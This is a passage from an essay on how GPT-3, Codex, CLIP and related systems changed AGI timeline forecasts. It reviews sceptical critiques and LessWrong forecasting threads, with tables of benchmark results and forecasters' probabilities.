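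CLIP also had weaknesses. It read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple statistical model, because its training data contained almost no pictures like them. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP did little to solve the problem of brittle generalisation, and mostly avoided it by training on so many pictures that few would be unfamiliar. At one picture per second, its training would have taken 405 years. They estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times more compute to match the best specialised systems across all the tests, which they called infeasible with the hardware of the time.

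That judgement looks too pessimistic given Jones's argument about an overhang. The best version of CLIP took 12 days to train on 256 chips, or about 8.4 chip-years. A thousand times that much compute would be about 24 times Li's figure for GPT-3, and would cost about $110 million at the rental price Li used. Jones thought large companies could already afford more than that. It is more doubtful that a trend measured over a 44-fold range of compute would continue over a further thousandfold increase.

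### Codex and GitHub Copilot

GPT-3 could write simple programs even though nobody had trained it to. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a set of GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters that were trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, runs on a related model.

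The researchers wrote 164 new problems, because solutions to most existing ones were already on GitHub. Each problem described a short function in words, and an answer counted as correct only if the program passed a set of tests, 7.7 on average. They generated 200 programs per problem and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

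Here c is the number of correct programs out of the 200, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If two of the 200 are correct, the chance of success is 1% with one attempt and 75% with 100. The table gives the average of this chance over all problems.

| Parameters | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
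| 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

The last column overstates Codex's usefulness as a product, because picking the one good program out of 100 requires tests that a user may not have. For forecasters, the smooth rise in both columns was more important. GPT-3's arithmetic had jumped unpredictably with size, but Codex's coding ability improved steadily over a thousandfold range of model sizes. The loss on code also followed a power law, falling by about 26% for each tenfold increase in parameters. These results provided some of the evidence that nostalgebraist had found missing, a measured link between scale, loss and an ability people would pay for.

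The comparison with other models shows how much the training data mattered. A GPT-3 model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the problems, while GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI with half as many parameters, solved about 11% after training on text that included code. More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that starting from a GPT model already trained on English made Codex's training faster but did not improve the final result, possibly because they had so much code. Codex is therefore good evidence that the recipe works on code, but it offers little support for the idea that general knowledge from text carries over to new skills, which reaching AGI through text alone would seem to require.

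Codex was also far from replacing programmers. On competition problems from another collection, it succeeded 0.02% of the time on its first attempt and 3.2% within 1,000 attempts. When a description listed several simple operations to perform in order, each additional one cut the success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a person who can program two steps can usually program five. Chen and colleagues thought that a strong student who had taken one introductory course would solve more of their 164 problems than Codex, despite having seen only a tiny fraction as much code.

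One experiment supported nostalgebraist's point that a model's answers can understate its abilities. When the code in the prompt contained subtle mistakes, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model, which suggests that larger models were better at continuing flawed code in the same style.

### How much people changed their forecasts

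Few people who named these systems as reasons to change their minds said by how much. *9 months since GPT-3 revolution* (anhinga-anhinga, 2021), a blog post of 28 February, grouped AlphaFold 2 with GPT-3 because both used attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of its input a transformer combines. The post concluded that "True AI" could emerge at any moment, possibly that year, but gave no probability. It argued that convolutional networks had taken more than 20 years to lead to AlexNet, while transformers had taken only three to lead to GPT-3. This comparison is a weak basis for a date, since much of the earlier wait was for affordable chips.

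In *AI Update, Late 2020*, the blogger Filip Piekniewski (2020) reviewed the same autumn, including AlphaFold, and still called the field a "slow motion train wreck". He was mostly judging the AI business, where he saw less money than at the peak of the hype and expected public funding to replace private. That view is compatible with AlphaFold 2 being a real advance. His funding forecast turned out to be wrong, given how much companies were spending by 2026.

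DALL-E helped change some people's attitude to scaling, though not necessarily their AGI forecasts. In *On Dall-E*, from September 2021, the blogger rhezab described having been an "Open AI hater" who complained that all the company did was scale. rhezab had thought that larger models would still lack common-sense concepts and would not generalise, but now called the complaint dumb.

Cotra's revision of August 2022 was the only one that came with numbers. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and calculated that everything she had seen and thought about since 2020 must have been about three times as likely if such AI was coming by then as if it was not. Codex, DALL-E and the rest can account for only part of that factor, since she had also lowered her threshold for transformative AI and had not followed individual advances closely. Codex was even slight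 evidence for a later date. She was surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models, and told a reader that she had expected coding assistants that people were more excited about.

### Why these were not four independent pieces of evidence

Cotra's starting figure of 15% can show why independence matters. Suppose that each of the four systems was 1.5 times as likely to appear if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it was not. If they were independent, a forecaster could multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, which would raise the probability from 15% to 47%. If all four reflected a single underlying fact, such as that transformers work well on many kinds of data, the forecaster should apply the factor only once, which would raise the probability to 21%.

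The three OpenAI systems were closely related. DALL-E was a version of GPT-3, Codex started from smaller models in the GPT-3 family, and CLIP processed text with a network based on GPT-2's. OpenAI chose all three projects, and some of the same people worked on them. Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the scaling-law measurements, also co-wrote the Codex paper. Someone who had already concluded from GPT-3 that transformers would work on many kinds of data had expected results like these, and should have changed their forecast little in response.

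AlphaFold 2 was more independent evidence, since a different company had built it with a specialised design and different data, but it was also the least informative about scaling. It supported the case for deep learning in general, which was already strong before 2020, much more than the claim that larger versions of one simple design would lead to AGI.

People also heard about these four systems because they had succeeded. Companies rarely announce projects that fail, and outsiders cannot tell how many attempts each success took. The slow caption predictor is known only because Radford and colleagues later found something better and described both. If OpenAI had tried ten new kinds of data and announced the three that worked, outsiders would have seen the same announcements as if it had tried only three and all of them had worked.

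### Shortening after successes without lengthening after disappointments

In a forum discussion after GPT-4's release in 2023, one commenter complained that people shortened their timelines after every success but did not lengthen them again when the success proved smaller than it had seemed. The commenter's main example was AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which led people to change their forecasts when they heard it was superhuman. According to the commenter, it was no longer superhuman once its clicking was limited to human speed and precision, but few people changed their forecasts back. The commenter also mentioned self-driving cars, which many people had expected by about 2018, and an attempt by OpenAI to solve olympiad mathematics problems, which some people took as a sign of progress even though it had mostly failed.

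The complaint rests on the rule that the average change in a forecast, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must be zero. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance and thinks there is a 30% chance of a striking success in the coming year. If that success would raise the forecast to 37%, its absence must lower it to 27%, because 0.3 × 37 + 0.7 × 27 = 30. Someone who raises the forecast after a success but never lowers it when none comes will end up with a short timeline whatever happens.

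Others disputed the examples. One participant had bet on self-driving taxis at even odds between 2016 and 2018 and found that most researchers and technology workers were more sceptical, so there may have been less false optimism to correct. The mathematics example also looks different now that AI has solved problems far harder than any olympiad's. Ignoring the failure at the time was still wrong, but the later success shows that lengthening a timeline after one disappointment can also be a mistake.

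Another participant replied that a forecaster should expect many small moves towards later dates while nothing happens, and larger moves towards earlier ones when a new model appears. This person's most likely date for AGI had drifted later for some time after GPT-3 because people were moving more slowly than expected, but recent activity had made the original view look largely right.

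## Readings of GPT-3 as evidence against general AI soon

Some forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier because of GPT-3. Others saw no reason to, or took its failures as a sign that AGI was far away. These sceptics often claimed that GPT-3 lacked some ability, that larger models of the same kind would lack it too, and that AGI would therefore arrive late. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. GPT-3 might fail a test because it was too small, or because the tester worded the question badly. Even if language models could never gain the ability by themselves, this would delay AGI only until someone found a way to add it.

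### Small gains from a hundredfold increase in size

Within days of the GPT-3 paper, nostalgebraist (2020) published a response called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and thought it had arguably been a fundamental advance, because it showed how powerful a much larger transformer could be when few people knew this. By May 2020 everyone knew, and other groups had already built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-3 showed the same thing again at a larger scale, and it scored well below the best fine-tuned systems on SuperGLUE.

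nostalgebraist also doubted that GPT-3 learned much from the examples in its prompt. One of OpenAI's graphs looked nearly flat after the first example. The arithmetic tests used 50 solved sums, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could tell a model that the first 49 had not. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from its training text, it should hardly need examples. If it could instead work out the rules of any formal system from examples, that would be a remarkable general ability, which nostalgebraist thought unlikely. A test on invented arithmetics, in which the plus sign means something else, could distinguish the two. Later models pass an easy version of this test, in which every example sum is one too high.

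Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that larger versions of the same design would become more capable and more general, and that GPT-3 had confirmed this. This is a good reply to the charge that the GPT-3 paper was unsurprising. nostalgebraist had expected existing trends to continue and so learned little when they did, but anyone who had doubted that they would had a reason to change their mind.

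nostalgebraist had pointed to tests on which scores levelled off before 175 billion parameters, and thought few-shot prompting was unlikely to catch up with fine-tuning on them. A commenter called dxu objected that a flat line might only mean the model was still too small, and listed eight tests on which small models had made little or no progress and larger ones had then improved quickly. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw mostly noise. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on WiC, a word-meaning test, but someone later closed half the gap with fine-tuned systems just by rewording the prompt, so at least part of that failure came from how it was tested.

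nostalgebraist gave no date for AGI, but did make two claims about later models. One was that people would always prefer fine-tuning to prompting as a practical tool. The other was that transformers could contribute to AGI only if developers found a better way than few-shot prompts to get at what the models knew. The first was wrong, since most people now use language models by typing instructions. The second has held up better, because those models follow instructions well partly thanks to further training on human feedback.

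In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticisms but withdrew the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. nostalgebraist had assumed that OpenAI was using few-shot prompts only to illustrate the model's properties, and was completely surprised when the company released the online interface.

### Failures of common sense

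In August 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model wrote fluently but had little grasp of the world. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. A month earlier, Kevin Lacker had questioned GPT-3 in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, using OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt. The table gives some of the prompts in shortened form.

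| Tester | Situation or question | GPT-3's continuation or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis | You add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it | "You are now dead." |
| Marcus and Davis | Your dining table is wider than the doorway | You cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half |
| Marcus and Davis | You are a lawyer due in court, your suit trousers are stained, and your bathing suit is clean | You wear the bathing suit to court |
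| Lacker | Which is heavier, a toaster or a pencil? | A pencil |
| Lacker | How many eyes does my foot have? | Two |
| Lacker | How many rainbows does it take to jump from Hawaii to seventeen? | Two |
| Lacker | A box holds two shoes. I add a pencil and remove one shoe. What is left? | A shoe |

Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 learned how people use words in relation to other words, but nothing about what the words refer to. They thought it ended the story with the juice drinker's death because stories in which someone with a cold smells nothing and drinks anyway often end in poisoning. They noted that GPT-2 had failed in the same ways, and concluded that more data would make a model more fluent but not more trustworthy. Downes, a writer on education, replied that these were all mistakes about language that happened to produce factual errors, and expected more data to help.

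Lacker was more impressed. GPT-3 correctly answered questions about how many legs a frog has and who beat whom for the world chess title. He wrote that ten years earlier he would have taken it for a person, but he also warned that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon showed how to get GPT-3 to reject nonsense questions. He told it that it was playing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples of nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger test with a slightly longer prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the sensible questions it rejected were ones that nobody could have expected it to answer, such as what the password to a stranger's email account is.

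Even with the new prompt, GPT-3 rejected a sensible question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, probably because one of the nonsense examples had mentioned both Hawaii and rainbows. It also answered that a bulldozer could fit inside a breadbox. Davis pointed out that people might say "yo be real" to a meaningful question if they were unlikely to know the answer, so he ran his own test in which GPT-3 could also reply "I don't know". A forum user who tried a similar distinction between nonsense and unknown answers with a later version found that it treated any question it could not answer as nonsense.

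Marcus and Davis had expected the defence that better prompts would help. They had found that GPT-3 called the juice safe when a prompt explained the task at length and offered two answers, "safe" and "dangerous". But they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the model, but less so for a forecaster, who wants to know whether the ability exists and whether developers could make it reliable.

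Forecasters also have reason to be careful with examples rescued by rewording the prompt, since a rewording can succeed by chance. If a model is guessing between two answers, someone who tries three wordings has an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of finding at least one that works. One success with a hand-picked prompt therefore shows very little, as does one failure with a default prompt. A better method is to choose a prompt using some questions and then test it on others, as the nonsense test mostly did. Its results suggest that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense much better than it had seemed to on Lacker's questions, but was still poor at judging what is physically possible.

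By 2022, newer versions of GPT-3 were doing better on some of Marcus and Davis's original examples. In one, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The 2020 model had ended the story with the founding of a cremation association, while a later version wrote that the ash made the drink more bitter, so the narrator poured it out. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to produce training data for a version called InstructGPT, and *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) suggested that improvements of this kind might come from the contractors correcting known mistakes by hand.

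If so, correct answers to famous questions would not be evidence of understanding, and new questions of the same kind would be a fairer test. Progress on new questions was uneven. One user asked a 2022 version of GPT-3 whether a window would still have broken if only one of two boys had thrown a rock at it, and got nonsense about half the time. ChatGPT, released that November, handled such questions well.

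By late 2026, the prediction that larger models would not reason much better was clearly wrong. AI had solved long-open mathematical problems, whose solutions no contractor could have supplied, though new kinds of training contributed as well as larger size. The complaint about trust has remained valid for longer than the examples, because models still sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Marcus and Davis gave no date for AGI in their article, and the failures they listed provided little basis for one.

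### Whether text alone can supply meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more philosophical objection, which does not depend on any particular mistake. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

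In 2021 Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, in a paper mainly about the social and environmental harms of building them. In 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim about later models. They wrote that language transmits only a small part of what people know. According to The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*, they concluded that no amount of further training would bring such systems close to human thinking.

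The best reply is that text contains much indirect information about the world, because the people who write it live in that world. A model that had read thousands of accounts of bears and sticks would be much better placed to give advice than the octopus, which had seen only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could answer that such a model still would not understand its own advice. But for a forecast, it matters only whether the advice works. OpenAI's definition of AGI, for example, is based on economically valuable work and requires no particular kind of understanding.

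The octopus story implies that a system trained on text will fail when a situation requires something that was not in that text. GPT-3's use of invented words was some evidence against this, and the mathematics that models did in 2026 is much stronger evidence, because a computer can check whether a new proof is correct. The leading models had by then also learned from pictures and feedback, so their success does not show what text alone could achieve. Even so, it shows that the objection was a poor reason to expect a long delay, because developers could add other data if text was not enough, and they began to do so within a few years.

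### LeCun's aeroplanes to the moon

LeCun had also criticised GPT-3 soon after its release, in a Facebook post of October 2020. He compared trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to go to the moon. The aeroplanes might break altitude records, he said, "but going to the moon will require a completely different approach". He granted that GPT-3 was entertaining and perhaps mildly useful for creative work, according to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020). In the same post he wrote that "GPT-3 doesn't have any knowledge of how the world actually works", as quoted in Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*.

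His evidence was a set of trials by Nabla, a medical technology company co-founded by two of his former Facebook colleagues. GPT-3 could find information in long documents and seemed helpful for booking appointments, but it overlooked a patient's 6 pm deadline. It also encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide. These are alarming failures in a medical product, and OpenAI had warned against using GPT-3 in healthcare. But as evidence about planning, they have the same weakness as Marcus and Davis's examples, because the testers could not tell whether the model lacked an ability or had not used it.

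The comparison with aeroplanes implies that further gains on benchmarks would not bring AGI closer, which is a stronger claim than the trials could support. The claim is also hard to test, because any new benchmark record would count as just another altitude record. LeCun's long timeline was older than GPT-3, and GPT-3 did not shorten it. In April 2017 he said that machines were decades away from matching human intelligence, according to Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*.

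He has kept to this position. The blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with millions of hours of driving data still had no self-driving cars. In an April 2026 talk, he said that language systems fool people into thinking they are smart but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, 2026). He made the same complaint about agents, which companies build to carry out tasks on their own.

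LeCun's criticism about planning no longer describes the best systems. By late 2026, agents based on language models often finished programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires breaking a task into steps and recovering from mistakes. His criticism is closer to the truth for physical work, where progress has been slower, though "completely helpless" is too strong. Machines also still need far more data than people to learn physical skills, as the example of the teenage driver illustrates.

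It is less clear whether LeCun was right that AGI needs a completely different approach. If training on images and by trial and error counts as a different approach, he was arguably right about GPT-3's design. But in that case, developers found much of what was missing within about four years, so the need for a new approach was weak evidence that AGI was decades away.

### Mitchell's analogy tests

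The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that machines would need to make good analogies before they could approach humanlike AI, as Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021) explains. In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* (August 2020), she tested the model on letter-string puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter had devised in the early 1980s. All the puzzles in the table except the last start from the same example, in which abc changes to abd. The answers are ones that people commonly accept.

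| String to change | A good answer | What the solver has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| pqr | pqs | The last letter moves one place along the alphabet |
| ppqqrr | ppqqss | Each pair of letters counts as one |
| mrrjjj | mrrjjjj | The groups grow in length, from one to two to three |
| xyz | wyz | Nothing follows z, so the change can run backwards from the other end |
| xpxqxr (after axbxcx changes to abc) | pqr | The x's are only padding |

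These puzzles need almost no factual knowledge, so they test abstraction better than trivia questions do. GPT-3 solved some of them after seeing examples, but on others it made mistakes that few people would make. Mitchell took such mistakes as a sign that it did not form concepts the way people do.

Two years later, the psychologist Taylor Webb and his colleagues compared GPT-3 with people on several kinds of analogy. They wrote new letter-string puzzles based on Hofstadter and Mitchell's and made a text version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of patterns. Without any training on the problems, GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most settings, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of a talk by Webb that Mitchell hosted. It did worse than people at matching stories with similar causes and effects, but GPT-4 was considerably better at this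 than GPT-3.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further by the time of Webb's study, so Mitchell could still have been right about the 2020 model. But the results show that its mistakes were a poor guide to what models of about that size could learn to do. Mitchell criticised the study and Webb replied, but they still disagreed about what the scores meant. A high score on text puzzles also doesn't show whether a model can find useful analogies in ordinary life, where nobody has already picked out the relevant features.

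Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* was about forecasts more generally. She argued that researchers had repeatedly been overconfident because of four mistaken assumptions:

- progress on a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence;
- what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines;
- words like "learn" and "understand" mean the same for programs as for people;
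- intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine can have it without a body.

The first assumption was the most relevant to GPT-3. Anyone who extrapolates from few-shot learning to AGI assumes that the two lie on one path, and they might not. But GPT-3 was a harder case for Mitchell's argument than a chess program, because it could attempt many tasks that nobody had trained it for. Her criticism of the second assumption helps explain why AI in 2026 can prove difficult theorems while robots still struggle with housework. Mitchell did not say when AGI would arrive. She gave reasons to distrust confident early dates, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to be confident that AGI is far away.

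### Barnett's three reasons for a long timeline

In 2021 Matthew Barnett made a case for late dates that depended much less on GPT-3's mistakes. He accepted that larger models would do many impressive things, including some that nobody expected, but thought that forecasts such as Cotra's neglected three causes of delay:

- **Slow adoption.** Most technologies take decades to have a large effect after someone first develops them.
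- **Overestimated generality.** In the 1950s and 1960s, many researchers thought that a program that could play chess would soon lead to programs for other tasks. Barnett saw no way to get a descendant of GPT-3 to manage a corporation.
- **Regulation.** Governments might restrict AI as they had restricted nuclear power, which Barnett believed could have been far cheaper.

He thought these delays would add a few decades even to fairly optimistic forecasts, and found it hard to see how transformative AI would arrive within 50 years.

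Readers objected that the argument proved too much, because one could say similar things about smartphones or reusable rockets. None of the three reasons explained why the delay should be decades instead of five years. One reader who agreed about adoption and regulation accounted for them by adding only about five years to the biological anchors estimate.

Others thought that AGI would spread faster than earlier inventions. A business has to reorganise to use a new machine, but an AI that could do everything a person does could take over existing jobs, much as a skilled immigrant does. A sceptic replied that Americans worked from home on an average of 5.8 days a month in 2020, so if AI took over all that work in a single year, the gain would be about 29%, only just above the 25% annual growth that some people use to define transformative AI. This estimate assumes that AI would do only the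 work people were already doing remotely. Cheap copies of the AI could do much more, though the need for physical work would still limit them.

Several readers pointed out that governments can restrict a product more easily than research inside a company. This matters if the forecast is about when someone builds AGI, but less if it is about when the economy changes, which is mostly what Barnett was forecasting.

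### Barnett's bet and reversal

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* challenged a forum post that gave a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of events would happen by the start of 2026. The prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes some of these events, including a score above 80% on every subject of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Another was a training run that used more than 10³⁰ operations, about three million times as many as GPT-3's, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.

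A second market page shows that they also offered a version that ran until 2030, at odds of three to one in their favour, so a 25% chance of winning would let them break even on average. Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and his co-author, Tamay Besiroglu, on 23 December 2023, more than two years before the earlier deadline. They were wrong about how fast benchmark scores and spending would grow, but the bet did not directly test when AI would transform the economy.

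Barnett had also changed his forecast by late 2022, when he wrote *Updating my AI timelines*. He gave a new median of 2047 for transformative AI and a most likely date of around 2035. His definition required world output to grow by more than 30% in a year, or an event of similar importance. He gave a 15% chance that the case for such AI was fundamentally wrong, and also allowed for regulation and unrelated catastrophes. If none of these applied, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039.

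Barnett changed his forecast mainly because of his experience with ChatGPT and other models. He had thought that reasoning through many steps would be very hard for language models, because one mistake could ruin the whole answer, but he now saw this as a much smaller obstacle. He said that he had mainly been ignorant of what GPT-3 could already do. When he tried it earlier, he got incoherent conversations and superficial replies, but he later decided that he had never been good at finding prompts. Poor prompts, the problem with Marcus and Davis's tests, had thus helped to keep his timeline long.

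His other reasons had less to do with GPT-3. He had built a forecasting model whose median was 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He had underestimated the returns to scale and the chance that companies would spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He also gave more weight to the possibility of AI speeding up AI research, and he noticed that almost everyone else was moving their forecasts earlier. That last reason is weaker than it looks because many of those people were reacting to the same models and to each other, though he tried to allow for this.

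The table compares his three original arguments with his later views.

| Argument in 2021 | Later view |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption | He still expected capable, general AI to arrive well before growth of 30% a year |
| Overestimated generality | He no longer agreed with some of what he had written and would have rewritten it |
| Regulation | He still thought people underrated it, but expected a delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20 |

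Barnett later moved further toward short timelines. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate in which he argued for them against Ege Erdil. Barnett's median for American economic growth above 5% a year was 2035 to 2040, and Erdil's was 2055 to 2060. These dates are not directly comparable with Barnett's 2047 forecast, which used a much higher threshold of 30% growth.

The argument from slow adoption has held up best. Capable models exist in 2026, but the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which criticises this argument, quotes a recent version of it, according to which organisations in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous still mostly use simple statistical models, decades after better methods appeared. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's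 tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

Some forecasters therefore still defend late dates without relying on GPT-3's early failures. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Extrapolating the trend in AI's economic impact would give about a decade, but the essay predicts that the trend will slow. Unlike most of the arguments from 2020, this one includes a date and a specific trend, so it can be tested against later economic data.

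## How far safety researchers and forum writers moved their dates

Most people who argued about GPT-3 in 2020 gave no date for AGI. A few AI safety researchers and forum writers did publish forecasts, and had published earlier ones to compare them with. Some also explained how much GPT-3 contributed to the change.

### Irpan's update

In August 2020, Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher interested mainly in robotics, compared his new forecast with the one he had made in 2015 in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work.

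| Chance that AGI has arrived | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan's median moved five years earlier, but his probability of AGI by 2045 rose from 10% to 50%. Part of that rise came from correcting his old forecast, which had put 40% of the probability in the five years after 2045, a distribution he now thought absurd. Research had also surprised him more often than he expected, not always pleasantly, so he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35.

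He had several reasons for moving the early dates forward instead of the late one back. In 2015 he had judged the difficulty of AGI by the research tools of the time, without allowing for better ones. Small improvements multiply, so ten that each make research 1.26 times as productive together make it ten times as productive. He had also expected a shortage of labelled data to hold the field back, because people have to write the labels. By 2020, models were learning much more from unlabelled pictures and text than he had expected. He had also guessed in 2015 that half of the progress towards AGI would come from more computing power and half from better algorithms. He now put the split at 65 to 35, which brought his dates forward because he expected computing power to grow more reliably than the supply of ideas.

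GPT-3 fitted all of this, but Irpan had changed his forecast before people began experimenting with it. GPT-3 prompted him to write the post, but he did not think that it was "by itself" a reason to change his views radically. He chose the size of the shift by gut feeling and told readers to choose their own. His main worry was that learning without labels might work well only for language. DALL-E and CLIP made this less likely five months after the post.

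### Fourteen forecasts on LessWrong

Irpan's post inspired a LessWrong thread the same month, in which the organisers asked people to draw their timelines for human-level AGI with an online tool called Elicit. Fourteen people did, and their individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100. The organisers' follow-up, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* (2020), combined the forecasts, giving more weight to comments with more votes. The combined median was June 2047, but the most likely date was November 2033.

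The most likely date was much earlier than the median because many participants split their forecasts into scenarios. They typically expected AGI between 2023 and 2033 if current methods were enough, and between 2035 and 2060 if it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Most also gave some probability to AGI arriving after 2100 or never. The table shows how widely the forecasts and the definitions differed.

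| Participant | What counted as AGI | Forecast in August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Transformative AI | 39% before 2030, median about 2035 |
| Ethan Perez | One system that can see, talk, act and reason | 25% from current methods, probably around 2029; overall median 2046 |
| SDM | An agent that can plan towards a goal and carry the plan out | 5% before 2030, with much of the rest around 2050 |
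| A participant who doubted that impressive demonstrations would soon change the economy | Radical economic, technological or scientific progress | Median 2079 |
| Mati Roy | AI better at any task than anyone alive in 2020 | 21% before 2100 |
| Tim Dettmers | AI that makes no "silly" mistakes | About 2035 to 2037 if quantum computers work well enough, otherwise never |

Perez's early scenario had three steps. He gave developers a three-quarters chance of first building a language model with human-level ability, which he expected to take about two and a half years. He gave them a two-thirds chance of then adding vision, which would take four more years, and an even chance of teaching the model to act, for example by browsing web pages, which would take another two.

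¾ × ⅔ × ½ = ¼

The median times add up to eight and a half years, or early 2029. For the other 75%, Perez assumed that AGI needed several breakthroughs, and he spread most of the probability evenly over the rest of the century. So although he described a path to AGI within a decade, his overall median was about the same as Irpan's.

Kokotajlo reasoned similarly but put more weight on the early years. He thought there was a good chance that AGI needed less than 100,000 times the computing power in use in 2020. In that case, companies could soon reach it with money they already had, much as Jones had argued. If it needed more than ten million times as much, he expected a long wait for new ideas. It would take a huge national or international project only if the requirement fell between those two figures. Ben Pace, another participant, thought that organising large engineering projects would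 slow progress even if the basic approach was right, and spread his forecast more evenly.

Kokotajlo and SDM disagreed mainly about whether a larger language model would learn to plan. SDM thought that GPT-3's successors might soon understand language as well as people do, but that scaling would not solve the separate problem of long-term planning. Kokotajlo replied that if the trends in compute and GPT performance continued, a model a thousand times larger would arrive in about three years and match people at almost all text-based tasks. Such a model would still not have met SDM's definition of AGI.

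Someone proposed a bet in which SDM would pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI came before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay SDM $22 if it didn't. SDM was willing, but Kokotajlo pointed out that if he won, he would either be dead or have much less use for money. Bets on short timelines generally have this problem, though for an earlier bet he had arranged to borrow his possible winnings in advance.

Dettmers and Perez both worked with language models, but they disagreed more about hardware than about GPT-3. Perez thought, partly from talking with Dettmers, that models more than a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would run into limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Dettmers thought ordinary computers were so close to their physical limits that they would never match the brain. Another commenter replied that new kinds of memory and faster connections could allow a ten-million-fold increase within 15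 years.

The user datscilly started from the age of the field instead of from any technology. AI research had been going for 64 years, counting from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. If the present is a random moment in the total wait for AGI, then

chance that AGI arrives within t more years = t / (64 + t)

This rule gives a 25% chance of AGI within 21 years and a 50% chance within 64, or by 2084. A commenter suggested counting the total years worked by all researchers instead of calendar years. Most of that work was done in the previous decade, so the rule would give a much earlier date. datscilly combined the rule with a scenario in which current methods were enough to reach AGI, which gave a 50% chance of it arriving between 2028 and 2045.

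### What changed minds in the thread

Only two people, Pace and Perez, announced in the thread that they had changed their forecasts, and they moved in opposite directions. Pace had given a 30% chance that humanity would stop anyone from building AGI on their own until it was safe. After another user called this wildly optimistic, he lowered it to 15%, even though the revised figure also covered the collapse of civilisation. He also raised his probability that current work would lead directly to AGI from 10% to 20%. After feedback from another researcher, Perez raised his probability of no AGI before 2100 from 5% to 15%.

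Several others changed their minds outside the thread. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* attributes the changes partly to the format. Participants attached probabilities to specific assumptions, so readers could see which ones they disagreed with, and they could spot suspiciously sharp peaks in the graphs. Participants also learned from one another's numbers. For example, several took seriously the possibility that a much larger GPT-3 would be enough for AGI.

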